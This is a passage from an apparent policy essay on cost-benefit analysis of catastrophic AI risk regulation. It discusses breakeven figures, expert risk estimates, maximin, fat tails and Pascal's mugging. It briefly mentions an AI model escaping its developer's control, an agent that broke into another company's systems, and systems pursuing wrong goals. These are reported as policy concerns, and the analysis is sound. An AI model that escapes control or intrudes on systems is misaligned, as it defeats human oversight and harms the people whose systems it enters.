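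The loss looks absurd because it is more than 100 times what the American economy produces in a year, but it is easier to understand per person. The rule costs each American $5.88 a year. Someone who would pay $1,300 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death should be willing to pay $5.88 to avoid a one-in-2.2-million chance.

The result is very different for an event just large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. If 50 people die and the damage is $1 billion, the total loss is $1.65 billion, counting each death as $13 million. The rule then fails the cost-benefit test even if it prevents one such event every year.

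| Harm | Loss | Reduction needed for a $2 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage | $1.65 billion | 1.2 events a year |
| An attack that does $1 trillion of damage | $1 trillion | 1 in 500 a year |
| A pandemic that kills 1 million Americans | $13 trillion | 1 in 6,500 a year |
| The death of all 340 million Americans | $4,420 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million a year |

A legislature that requires developers to study the smallest events that meet its definition of a catastrophe should therefore keep the cost of compliance low, or justify a high cost by the larger disasters that the duty would also help prevent. California has mostly kept the cost low.

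Breakeven analysis is most useful when an agency compares the required reduction in risk with the total risk. In the earlier example, each of eight models had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of enabling a trillion-dollar attack, for a total of about eight in 10,000. The $2 billion rule would have to reduce that risk by 20 in 10,000 to break even, so it would fail the test even if it removed all the risk. The $160 million testing rule would have to remove only a fifth of the risk. If each model's chance were instead one in a million, the testing rule would have to remove 20 times as much risk as exists.

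For a catastrophe that would kill all Americans, the comparison favors regulation over a wide range of risk estimates. If the yearly risk is one in 10,000, the $2 billion rule can break even by removing less than half a percent of it. If the risk is one in a million, the rule has to remove 45 percent of it, and if the risk is one in ten million, the rule cannot break even.

The reduction needed in the last row, one in 2.2 million, is too small to measure, so a regulator could claim it for almost any requirement. Opponents could likewise argue that the rule might slow careful American developers and give a careless foreign rival the lead, raising the risk by the same amount, which would be enough to double the rule's cost. An agency that relies on such a small reduction should at least explain how the rule would achieve it.

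### Shulman and Thornley's argument

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to guard against catastrophes than governments do now, even without counting people who might live in the future. They are responding to longtermism, the view that the enormous number of those people is the main reason to prevent human extinction.

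They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. These combine to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent.

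They then list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation runs as follows:

1. A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
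2. At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting that sum at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.
4. The package costs $400 billion, so it passes.

They actually expect a reduction of 0.5 points. At that reduction, with a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are about 20 times the cost. Both discount rates come from Circular A-4.

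The cautious calculation has less room for error than it may seem. If the package lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, its benefits would be $323 billion and it would fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1 figure by imagining many worlds that differ in whatever is uncertain about this one, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This makes their estimate easier to picture but provides no evidence for it.

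Shulman and Thornley's case is also mainly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemize. On the same cautious figures, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the ten-year risk by about one in 65,000. That is a much easier target, but they are thinking more of research than of compulsory rules. Unlike failed research, a useless rule can still delay people's use of a product.

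The probabilities come from informed judgment. Ord reached 10 percent for AI by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was 5 percent for human extinction or permanent loss of control. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and mention that slight changes in wording implausibly changed researchers' answers in an earlier survey. A court would probably accept such figures as evidence that the danger deserves attention, but it could reasonably doubt a rule that depended on 5 percent being closer to the truth than 0.5 percent.

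### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a country should spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, and many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. Jones is now on leave from Stanford University and working at Anthropic, but he wrote this paper and an earlier one on AI risk before he went there, as Platypus Economics discloses.

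In his baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the danger comes once, at the end of a decade. Money can remove half of this risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. A person's remaining life is worth $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If *x* is the share of GDP that the country spends on safety each year, the remaining risk is

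0.5% + 0.5% × *e*^(−6.9*x*).

The first term is the risk that spending cannot remove. The second falls as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. The model solves for the share at which a little more safety is worth exactly what people give up for it.

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
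| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the baseline's other assumptions, an initial risk of 0.1 percent is low enough that the best amount is zero.

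These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. In the model, a year's income is $56,000 a person, and spending all of it lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the end of the decade, since people will be ten years older and have less time left. The reduction is therefore worth $18,750 a person, a third of its cost. The first dollars spent reduce the risk more than the last, but even they return less than 50 cents each.

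The problem seems to be that Jones's equations include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year of the consumption that people give up. When all ten years of cost are included, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. His claim that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified under most assumptions no longer holds after this correction.

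The correction does not settle whether AI safety deserves more money, because the baseline assumption about how much spending reduces risk is very pessimistic. In the baseline, spending about $30 trillion, roughly a year of American output, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At the rate that applies to the first dollars, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion would lower it by less than 0.005 points, whereas they assume 0.1. If money is as effective as they think, optimal spending in the corrected model is still more than 1 percent of GDP a year.

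The two papers' values for the most important number thus differ by a factor of about 20, and neither value was measured. Evidence about whether a particular safeguard works is therefore more useful to a regulator than another survey about the chance of doom. A $160 million testing rule would cost about one two-hundred-thousandth of American output, so arguments about the best share of GDP to spend are barely relevant to it. The rule's benefit depends on whether the tests find dangerous abilities and whether developers then fix them.

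### Delayed benefits

A rule that delays a model also delays whatever good the model would do. Opponents of regulation consider this the largest cost, but both papers leave it out. Jones assumes that AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on safety along the way, and Shulman and Thornley's package would not keep any AI product off the market.

Jones's earlier paper compared AI's benefits with its dangers more directly. In the version that Platypus Economics describes, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of destroying humanity. Over 40 years, humanity would have a one-in-three chance of being destroyed, but if it survived, people would be about 45 times richer. People should accept this risk if each 10 percent rise in income always adds the same amount of well-being. If well-being instead levels off once people are rich, they should reject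 it, and even small risks become hard to justify.

The answer changes again if AI also cures diseases. People would then weigh a risk to their lives against a longer life, and Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking even if people gain little from more wealth.

Delaying new models can greatly increase a rule's cost. If, purely for illustration, new models would prevent 60,000 American deaths from disease each year, a testing rule that delayed this by one month would result in 5,000 more deaths. Those deaths would be valued at $65 billion, more than 30 times the $2 billion cost of the demanding rule. The combined cost would be justified in that year if the rule lowered the chance of all Americans dying by one in 66,000. If the rule's only benefit were preventing trillion-dollar attacks, it would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by nearly 7 percentage points.

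A month's delay in releasing a chatbot would rarely delay a cure by a month. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, and a regulator could let medical researchers use a model while testing continues. A disaster might also lead governments to ban useful systems for years, so a rule that prevents a disaster can also protect AI's benefits. An agency should estimate which products a rule would delay and for how long, rather than multiply the industry's most optimistic forecast of AI's benefits by the length of the test.

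### Whose lives count

Both papers count only American lives in their main results, much as Circular A-4 directs agencies to do. If an extinction-level event killed all eight billion people on Earth and an agency valued each life at $13 million, the loss would be about 24 times the American loss alone, and the $2 billion rule would break even if it reduced the probability of extinction by one in 52 million. Values based on willingness to pay are lower in poorer countries, so using country-specific values would give a smaller multiple.

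Counting benefits to people in other countries is useful when one country cannot justify a measure alone. Shulman and Thornley imagine a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, the project would cost the United States more than it would gain, but a group of countries could share the cost so that each gains more than it pays. An international system for testing frontier models might work similarly, since tests that make a model safer in one country also protect its neighbors.

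Jones's table shows that counting even a modest number of future generations nearly doubles the best level of spending. Shulman and Thornley advise against basing government policy on those generations' interests, because if the loss of all future people counted in full, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify almost any sacrifice today, which voters would not accept. They suggest counting whatever living citizens are willing to pay to benefit later generations. At $5 per American, this would come to $1.65 billion a year.

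That is a sensible limit for an agency that has to defend its figures. Counting future generations also matters less for most frontier rules than the philosophical dispute might suggest. It does not change the estimated harm from an attack that kills 50 people. If the yearly risk of extinction is one in 10,000 and the $2 billion rule removes even 1 percent of that risk, the rule passes easily without counting future generations.

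### Borrowing from terrorism insurance

Breakeven analysis needs an estimate of the loss, but nobody systematically collects such estimates for AI disasters short of extinction. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying a program the Treasury Department runs for terrorism. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation.

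After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with private insurers. The Treasury now writes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate their claims and how much the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack takes down a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

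Carpenter and colleagues propose that the government write similar scenarios for AI, such as an attack on the power grid or the release of an engineered pathogen. They expect officials to notice weaknesses while writing the scenarios, and insurers to get better at estimating losses that have never occurred. In one modeled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. To break even against a loss of that size, a rule costing $2 billion would have to lower the yearly chance of the event by one in 120.

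They concede that an AI disaster could spread around the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to model than a bomb. But they reply that insurers already study epidemics and cyberattacks, and that terrorism too seemed impossible to insure in late 2001. This argument is persuasive for an attack on a bank or a water system, where the damage looks much the same whether or not the attacker used AI. It is much less persuasive for an AI model that escapes its developer's control, because nobody knows what claims would result.

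Insurers' losses also differ from society's losses. For its 2024 scenario of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, the Treasury told insurers to assume that they would pay only medical expenses for injured workers. A cost-benefit analysis would value each life lost at $13 million and include uninsured damage. An agency using insurers' estimates would have to add these losses itself to avoid undervaluing safety rules.

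Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers' discipline would also calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. That seems doubtful, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and asks how much it would cost, not how likely it is. A vivid scenario with a large dollar figure could just as easily alarm people. The exercise is still worth a few million dollars a year, because it would replace invented figures like the trillion-dollar attack with estimates that outsiders could check.

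Estimates of how often such events happen would have to come from another source. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the one for aviation safety, to supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses. The database would soon help insurers price common failures, such as a bookkeeping assistant that misreads receipts. But it might go decades without recording an attack that kills thousands, and that absence would be consistent with a yearly risk of either one in 100 or one in a million.

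## Harms of unknown probability or unlimited size

Regulators don't know how likely a catastrophic AI attack is, and they might not know how bad one could get. These problems often occur together, but they complicate the expected-harm calculation in different ways. A gambler who bets $10 on a coin that may be loaded can't lose more than $10, but doesn't know the probability of losing it. An insurer with excellent records of how often a river floods can estimate the probability of a flood, but the loss has no upper limit and could be far larger than any in the records.

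### Degrees of not knowing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Sunstein (2024) builds on this distinction in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. People face risk when they can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, Knightian uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but can't assign any probabilities, and ignorance when they can't even list the outcomes. Between risk and Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein puts bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies in some range, such as 10 to 20 percent. Bounded uncertainty is almost ordinary risk when the range is 1.99 to 2 percent, and almost pure uncertainty when it is 1 to 99 percent.

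The bookkeeping firm faces risk, because it can count the customers who have been penalized because of its software. The earlier range for the public frontier model, from one in 10,000 to one in a million a year, is bounded uncertainty, provided someone can defend both ends. An outsider may be in plain ignorance about the internal model.

Bounded uncertainty matters little when every value in the range supports the same decision. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. An agency should adopt it without worrying about where the benefits fall in that range. The AI testing rule is harder to decide on because its yearly cost of $160 million falls inside its range of benefits, $4 million to $400 million.

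The principle of insufficient reason, an old suggestion for such cases, treats every possibility as equally likely when nobody has grounds to favor one. Sunstein calls it arbitrary, and the testing rule illustrates why. If every probability between one in a million and one in 10,000 is equally likely, the rule's expected benefit is $202 million and it passes. But someone equally ignorant might spread the odds evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the chance is as likely to be between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. The expected benefit is then only $86 million, and the rule fails.

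An agency can also wait for better information. Circular A-4 lists deferral as an option but warns that delay has costs. An agency without enough information to judge a rule usually can't estimate those costs either.

### Maximin and Rawls's three conditions

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Sunstein borrows an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should presumably choose B, though A might be better if it were known that A was almost certain to bring the $100 and B the slap.

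John Rawls, the political philosopher, used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to work out which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He didn't recommend the rule for everyday decisions. He thought it made sense when three conditions held together:

1. The chooser can't assign probabilities, or has very little confidence in them.
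2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the amount that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could turn out in ways that the chooser could hardly accept.

In 2006, Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for regulators, under which a government should act to avoid the worst case when all three hold. He added that the threat must be realistic, so that a government needn't prepare for every imaginable disaster. He thought climate change qualified because it is too complex for anyone to estimate the probabilities reliably, its effects might be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilizing emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy.

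That last step loosens Rawls's second condition considerably, because someone who can manage a cost may still care about it a great deal. Gardiner also thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the principle, and the philosopher Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, starting with the one he finds weakest, that the principle is trivial. People should obviously pay a dollar to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions cost far more and can remove good outcomes along with bad ones. He points out that eliminating AI's worst case would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Yet this objection probably matters most for AI policy, because it challenges the condition that little is lost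 by following maximin.

Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of disaster, while another offers a mediocre life at best and something just short of disaster at worst. Maximin selects the second, which hardly anyone would choose. Sunstein replies that the example assigns probabilities, which are unavailable under Knightian uncertainty. His reply works only when the probabilities are entirely unknown. A regulator who knows that a terrible outcome has a chance of between 0.02 and 0.05 percent would still have to disregard how small that chance is to follow maximin.

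Milton Friedman and other economists denied that uncertainty of this kind exists. They argued that people who cross a road or board a plane act as if they had put a number on the danger, so an observer can infer the number from their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his Labradors, but that this doesn't give the dogs good information about traffic. He asks on what basis anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

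He thinks the strongest objection is that pure uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range. He accepts this but insists that the rare cases matter and that some are happening now.

He then proposes rough cost-benefit balancing for regulators who have no probabilities. They should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or, at worst, a loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, since a ban avoids any risk of that loss. That seems foolish if the country can easily absorb $10 million. If the worst case were the death of millions and the best case a slightly better search engine, the same comparison would favor the ban.

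Balancing requires people to estimate roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which they can often do without knowing how likely either is. It also guards against spending everything on one danger. A society that faced 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and spent heavily to remove the first, might have nothing left for ordinary dangers with a 90 percent chance of happening.

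Despite his objections, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they turn out to be excessive, when a genuine catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting would be imprudent.

### Why a regulator may have to use numbers

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that policymakers cannot do without probabilities. An official considering a rule must either adopt it or not, and either choice is a bet on how the costs compare with the benefits.

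He supports this with a Dutch book argument. Suppose a woman would sell a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if an AI-assisted attack happens this decade, and another for 60 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. A buyer who takes both pays 90 cents and is certain to collect $1. She can avoid a sure loss only by setting prices that follow the rules of probability. The usual objection is that she can refuse to sell tickets. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker can't opt out this way, because society bears the loss if the policy is wrong.

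The argument shows that an official's choice implies only a limited claim about the risk. If the tests would halve the risk, the testing rule breaks even when each model has a one-in-25,000 yearly chance of enabling the trillion-dollar attack. An official who accepts that assumption and adopts the rule on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the chance were higher than that. But the official would make the same choice whether they believed the chance was one in 20,000 or one in 20, and the choice is not evidence for either belief.

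Phillips-Robins is more persuasive about the practical failings of maximin. He imagines a heart drug that would save thousands of lives, with a 0.001 percent chance that its trials missed a serious long-term danger. Under maximin, regulators would have to reject the drug. Gardiner restricts the rule to plausible dangers, but someone must then choose a numerical probability below which a danger no longer counts as plausible. In many cases, either choice could also lead to catastrophe. For example, research on new pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

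He adds that maximin can't guide everyday policy, because almost no measure removes the worst case. The testing rule is an example, and the result is odder than he says. The worst outcome without the rule is a trillion-dollar attack, and the worst outcome with it is the same attack plus $160 million spent on tests that failed to prevent it. Strict maximin therefore implies that the tests should not be required. It can support a ban that would remove the danger, but it doesn't count a reduction in the danger's probability, which is all that most safety rules can achieve.

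He would instead require agencies to quantify costs and benefits as far as possible and also make a convincing case in words. An agency would publish its estimates, show how uncertain they are, and explain how the rule is supposed to work. This is closer to Sunstein's rough balancing than the dispute over Knight suggests. Both approaches compare the size of the gains and losses without letting a single doubtful figure decide the matter. They differ mainly over whether an agency should publish a probability that it can't defend. For the testing rule, it could publish the one-in-25,000 figure instead and explain why the chance is probably above or below it.

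### Precaution and frontier AI

Legal scholars have applied both approaches to AI. Tokson's *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) defends maximin. It responds to *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, which argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to justify limiting anyone's freedom. Tokson replies that governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities. He supported California's SB 1047 as a small first step, two weeks before Governor Newsom vetoed it.

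Tokson also thinks that people can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into parts. They can ask how likely it is that someone will build AI far more capable than humans, that its goals will conflict with human interests, and that it will then wipe humanity out. Some history bears on each question, such as the steady improvement of AI systems, the many existing systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and the species that humans have driven extinct. This history gives the estimates some basis, but they are still imprecise. If someone thinks each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent.

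His case for maximin is also in tension with the survey he relies on, in which, he says, most AI experts gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of 10 percent or more. If officials believe that figure, expected harm is enough to justify a great deal of regulation and they don't need maximin. If they distrust it, they need some other reason to think the threat is realistic. Strict maximin also wouldn't have justified a law like SB 1047, which would have made a catastrophe less likely but still possible.

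McGinnis (2022) makes the opposite case in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*. He argues that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, so regulators can't tell which lines of research would lead to it and would obstruct useful work by mistake. He adds that rules in one country might give rogue nations an advantage, and that an international agreement would fail because nobody could verify what researchers were doing in another country. He would rather subsidize safe AI development, which he says would also teach people more about the dangers.

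McGinnis was writing before ChatGPT, and his argument about timing has weakened the most since then. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, regulators have something definite to examine, though the harm is far smaller than human extinction. His worry about picking out dangerous research applies less to laws like SB 53, which require developers to publish and report but don't forbid any line of work. His argument about verification has weakened much less, because regulators still can't independently check a developer's computation figures, even in their own country.

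In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use international law to reply to McGinnis. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures." Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that this precautionary principle now extends beyond the environment and obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. This reading is bold because, as they acknowledge, lawyers still dispute what the principle requires, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general rule.

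Their answer to the cost-benefit objection depends on the word "cost-effective." A cost-effective measure reaches a given goal as cheaply as possible, whereas a cost-benefit test also asks whether the goal is worth the cost. They note that critics of AI regulation often cite Sunstein against the precautionary principle, although his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) allows for an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" when a disaster is possible and its probability is unknown. They are right about the book, but a government can't use cost-effectiveness to decide how much safety to aim for, and in his 2024 article Sunstein makes the case for precaution depend partly on its cost.

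#### Is little lost by being careful?

Whether AI meets Rawls's second condition depends on the precaution. The figures here come from the earlier examples, several of which were invented.

| Precaution | What the country gives up | Is the loss small? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports from 15 large developers | About $12 million a year at the highest estimate | Yes |
| Safety tests for eight developers | $160 million a year | Yes, if the tests don't delay useful products |
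| Tests that hold back every new model for a month | Possibly thousands of lives, if the models would speed up medicine | Uncertain |
| A pause on all advanced AI development | Most of the gains from new models for as long as it lasts | No, unless those gains are much smaller than most people expect |

Reports and tests easily meet the condition. A cost of $160 million is small next to the trillions of dollars that some people expect AI to add to the economy, and people who expect it to add little have less reason to fear slowing it down. Rawls's argument for precaution is therefore fairly strong for these measures, even though the strict maximin rule doesn't recommend them.

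A pause, such as the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, fails the condition as Rawls stated it. It might pass Gardiner's looser version, which allows a large sacrifice if society can manage it and the threatened loss is far worse. But if more capable AI would have stopped a pandemic that kills a billion people, the worst case with a pause may be as bad, or nearly as bad, as the worst case without one. Supporters of a pause need to show that extinction is a realistic enough threat to outweigh that possibility, so they have to argue about probabilities.

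### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An agency might know every probability and still be unable to calculate expected harm. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) explains how this could happen with climate change, and economists have argued over the paper ever since.

Some losses have a fat-tailed probability distribution, meaning that extreme values are probable enough to dominate the average or even make it infinite. Human heights, by contrast, follow a bell curve, on which extremes are so rare that nobody has ever been nine feet tall. Stock prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins reports that between 1871 and 2021 the American stock market's best month was a rise of 50.3 percent and its worst a fall of 26.4 percent. On a bell curve with the same average and spread, the record rise and fall would each have been about 15 percent. Pandemics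 also have fat tails, and the few largest account for most of the deaths.

Climate scientists gave a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees Celsius, which implies a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees. The same evidence is consistent with a thin tail, where warming above six degrees is very unlikely, and with a fat tail, where the chance of warming above ten degrees is more than 1 percent.

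Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the model fattens the tail of the distribution of losses. Suppose economists think future losses follow a bell curve but have too little data to know how wide it is. They must allow for wide curves as well as narrow ones, and the average of all those curves has a fatter tail than a single bell curve. More data helps, but extreme losses are rare, so data about them is scarce.

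He combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar matters more to people when they are poorer. His result, the dismal theorem, says that under certain conditions

*E*[*M*] = *β* ∫ *e*^(−*ηy*) *f*(*y*) d*y* = ∞.

*M* is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one extra unit in the future, and *E*[*M*] is its expected value. *β* is a discount for time. *y* is the growth of consumption between now and then, on a logarithmic scale, so a very negative *y* means ruin. *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *y*. *η* measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people get poorer. At *η* = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and a million times as much if it has fallen to a thousandth.

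The integral multiplies the value of an extra unit of consumption at each level of growth by its probability density and adds up the results. As consumption approaches zero, that value rises without limit. On a bell curve the density shrinks faster than the value rises, so the total is finite. With a fat tail it may not be. A fall in consumption to a millionth is twice as far on the logarithmic scale as a fall to a thousandth. If the density declines with the fourth power of the distance, it is 16 times lower at the deeper fall, but an extra unit is worth a million times as much there. Each further step toward zero consumption therefore adds more to the total than the last. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up nearly everything it consumes today to protect the future.

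### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, granted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions. But he found that the theorem fails in a wide range of uncertain situations, because it requires the distribution to have a fat enough tail and people's exposure to loss to be unlimited. If consumption can't fall below some minimum, or if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, the theorem's result is no longer infinite.

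Those conditions are hard to accept literally. People take small risks of death every day to save a few minutes, so they don't treat dying as infinitely bad. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about societies, and adds that extinction limits how bad things can get. In a 2011 exchange with Weitzman, the economist Robert Pindyck argued that once the value of an extra unit of consumption has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one. Weitzman (2011) said in the same exchange that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular way he expressed them.

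His basic idea still holds when the expected loss is finite. An economist can make it finite by capping the possible damage, but the result then depends on the cap. Suppose an AI disaster that does more than $1 billion of damage has a one-in-100 chance each year, and that the chance falls by a factor of ten whenever the damage rises by a factor of 100. A disaster above $100 billion then has a chance of one in 1,000, and one above $10 trillion a chance of one in 10,000. Without a cap, the expected loss is infinite.

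| Largest loss the agency counts | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $190 million |
| $10 trillion | $2 billion |
| $4,420 trillion (the death of all Americans, at $13 million each) | $42 billion |
| $104,000 trillion (the death of everyone on Earth, at the same value) | $204 billion |

A rule that costs $2 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk at every level would be worth $200 million a year with the $10 trillion cap and $4.2 billion with the cap based on all American lives. The rule would fail a cost-benefit test with the first cap and pass with the second, even though the evidence about AI is the same. The choice of cap is a choice about what to value, such as whether to count foreign lives, and an agency should defend it openly on those grounds.

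The cap hardly matters if the tail is thinner. If the chance falls by a factor of 1,000 whenever the damage rises by a factor of 100, the expected loss is $28 million with the lowest cap and $30 million with the highest. To know which pattern holds, a regulator would need to compare disasters of very different sizes, and AI has so far caused no large ones. The regulator could instead study how each kind of harm would happen. The damage from an attack on one bank's software may have natural limits that the damage from a contagious pathogen lacks.

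### Pascal's mugging

Even a finite loss can dominate a calculation if it is large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging," after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet. An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. The man doesn't believe him. But if he gives the promise one chance in a trillion of being true, a reward worth $1,000 trillion has an expected value of $1,000, which is more than the $100 in his wallet, and the mugger can raise that value by promising more.

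Regulators have faced milder versions of this problem. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Phillips-Robins recalls that the judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At that value, even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the planet is an expected loss of at least $600 million, so a physicist's vague suggestion could stop an experiment.

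Pascal's mugging, a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, is harder to reject than it sounds. Nearly everyone would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. Most would then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on. If each step cuts the chance by a thousandth of a percent of its previous value, it falls to one in a million after about 1.4 million steps. Someone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was the mistake, even though each one looks reasonable.

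Phillips-Robins's best answer is that bigger promises deserve less belief. It is easy to believe that a program will save ten lives, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. If the probability of the benefit falls faster than its promised size grows, a bigger promise has a lower expected value, and the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

In *Rules for Robots*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel uses Pascal's mugging to argue against AI regulation. He complains that advocates use extinction to shut down debate, since almost any cost looks worthwhile if it slightly reduces the chance of losing everyone. In such cases, he would have regulators set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. But he concedes that strict controls can be sensible when a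 danger is fairly likely as well as devastating and irreversible, such as software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens.

Broughel is less convincing when he argues that resilience, by which he means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with dangers, should be the default. He tabulates eight scenarios for advanced AI and finds that resilience is better in four, while either approach might be better in the other four. But this count doesn't reflect how likely each scenario is or how much is at stake in it. It relies again on the principle of insufficient reason and has the same defect, which is that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the table split the most dangerous scenario into five rows, it would look quite different.

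### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

The obvious reply to Broughel is that many people who study AI think the chance of catastrophe is far from negligible, unlike the chance that the mugger will keep his promise. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5 percent on some wordings of the question and 10 percent on another. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, so Tokson's statement that a majority did so is true of at most one wording.

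Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of natural language processing researchers agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. A regulator can learn from this result that many experts consider such a catastrophe possible, but not how likely they think it is.

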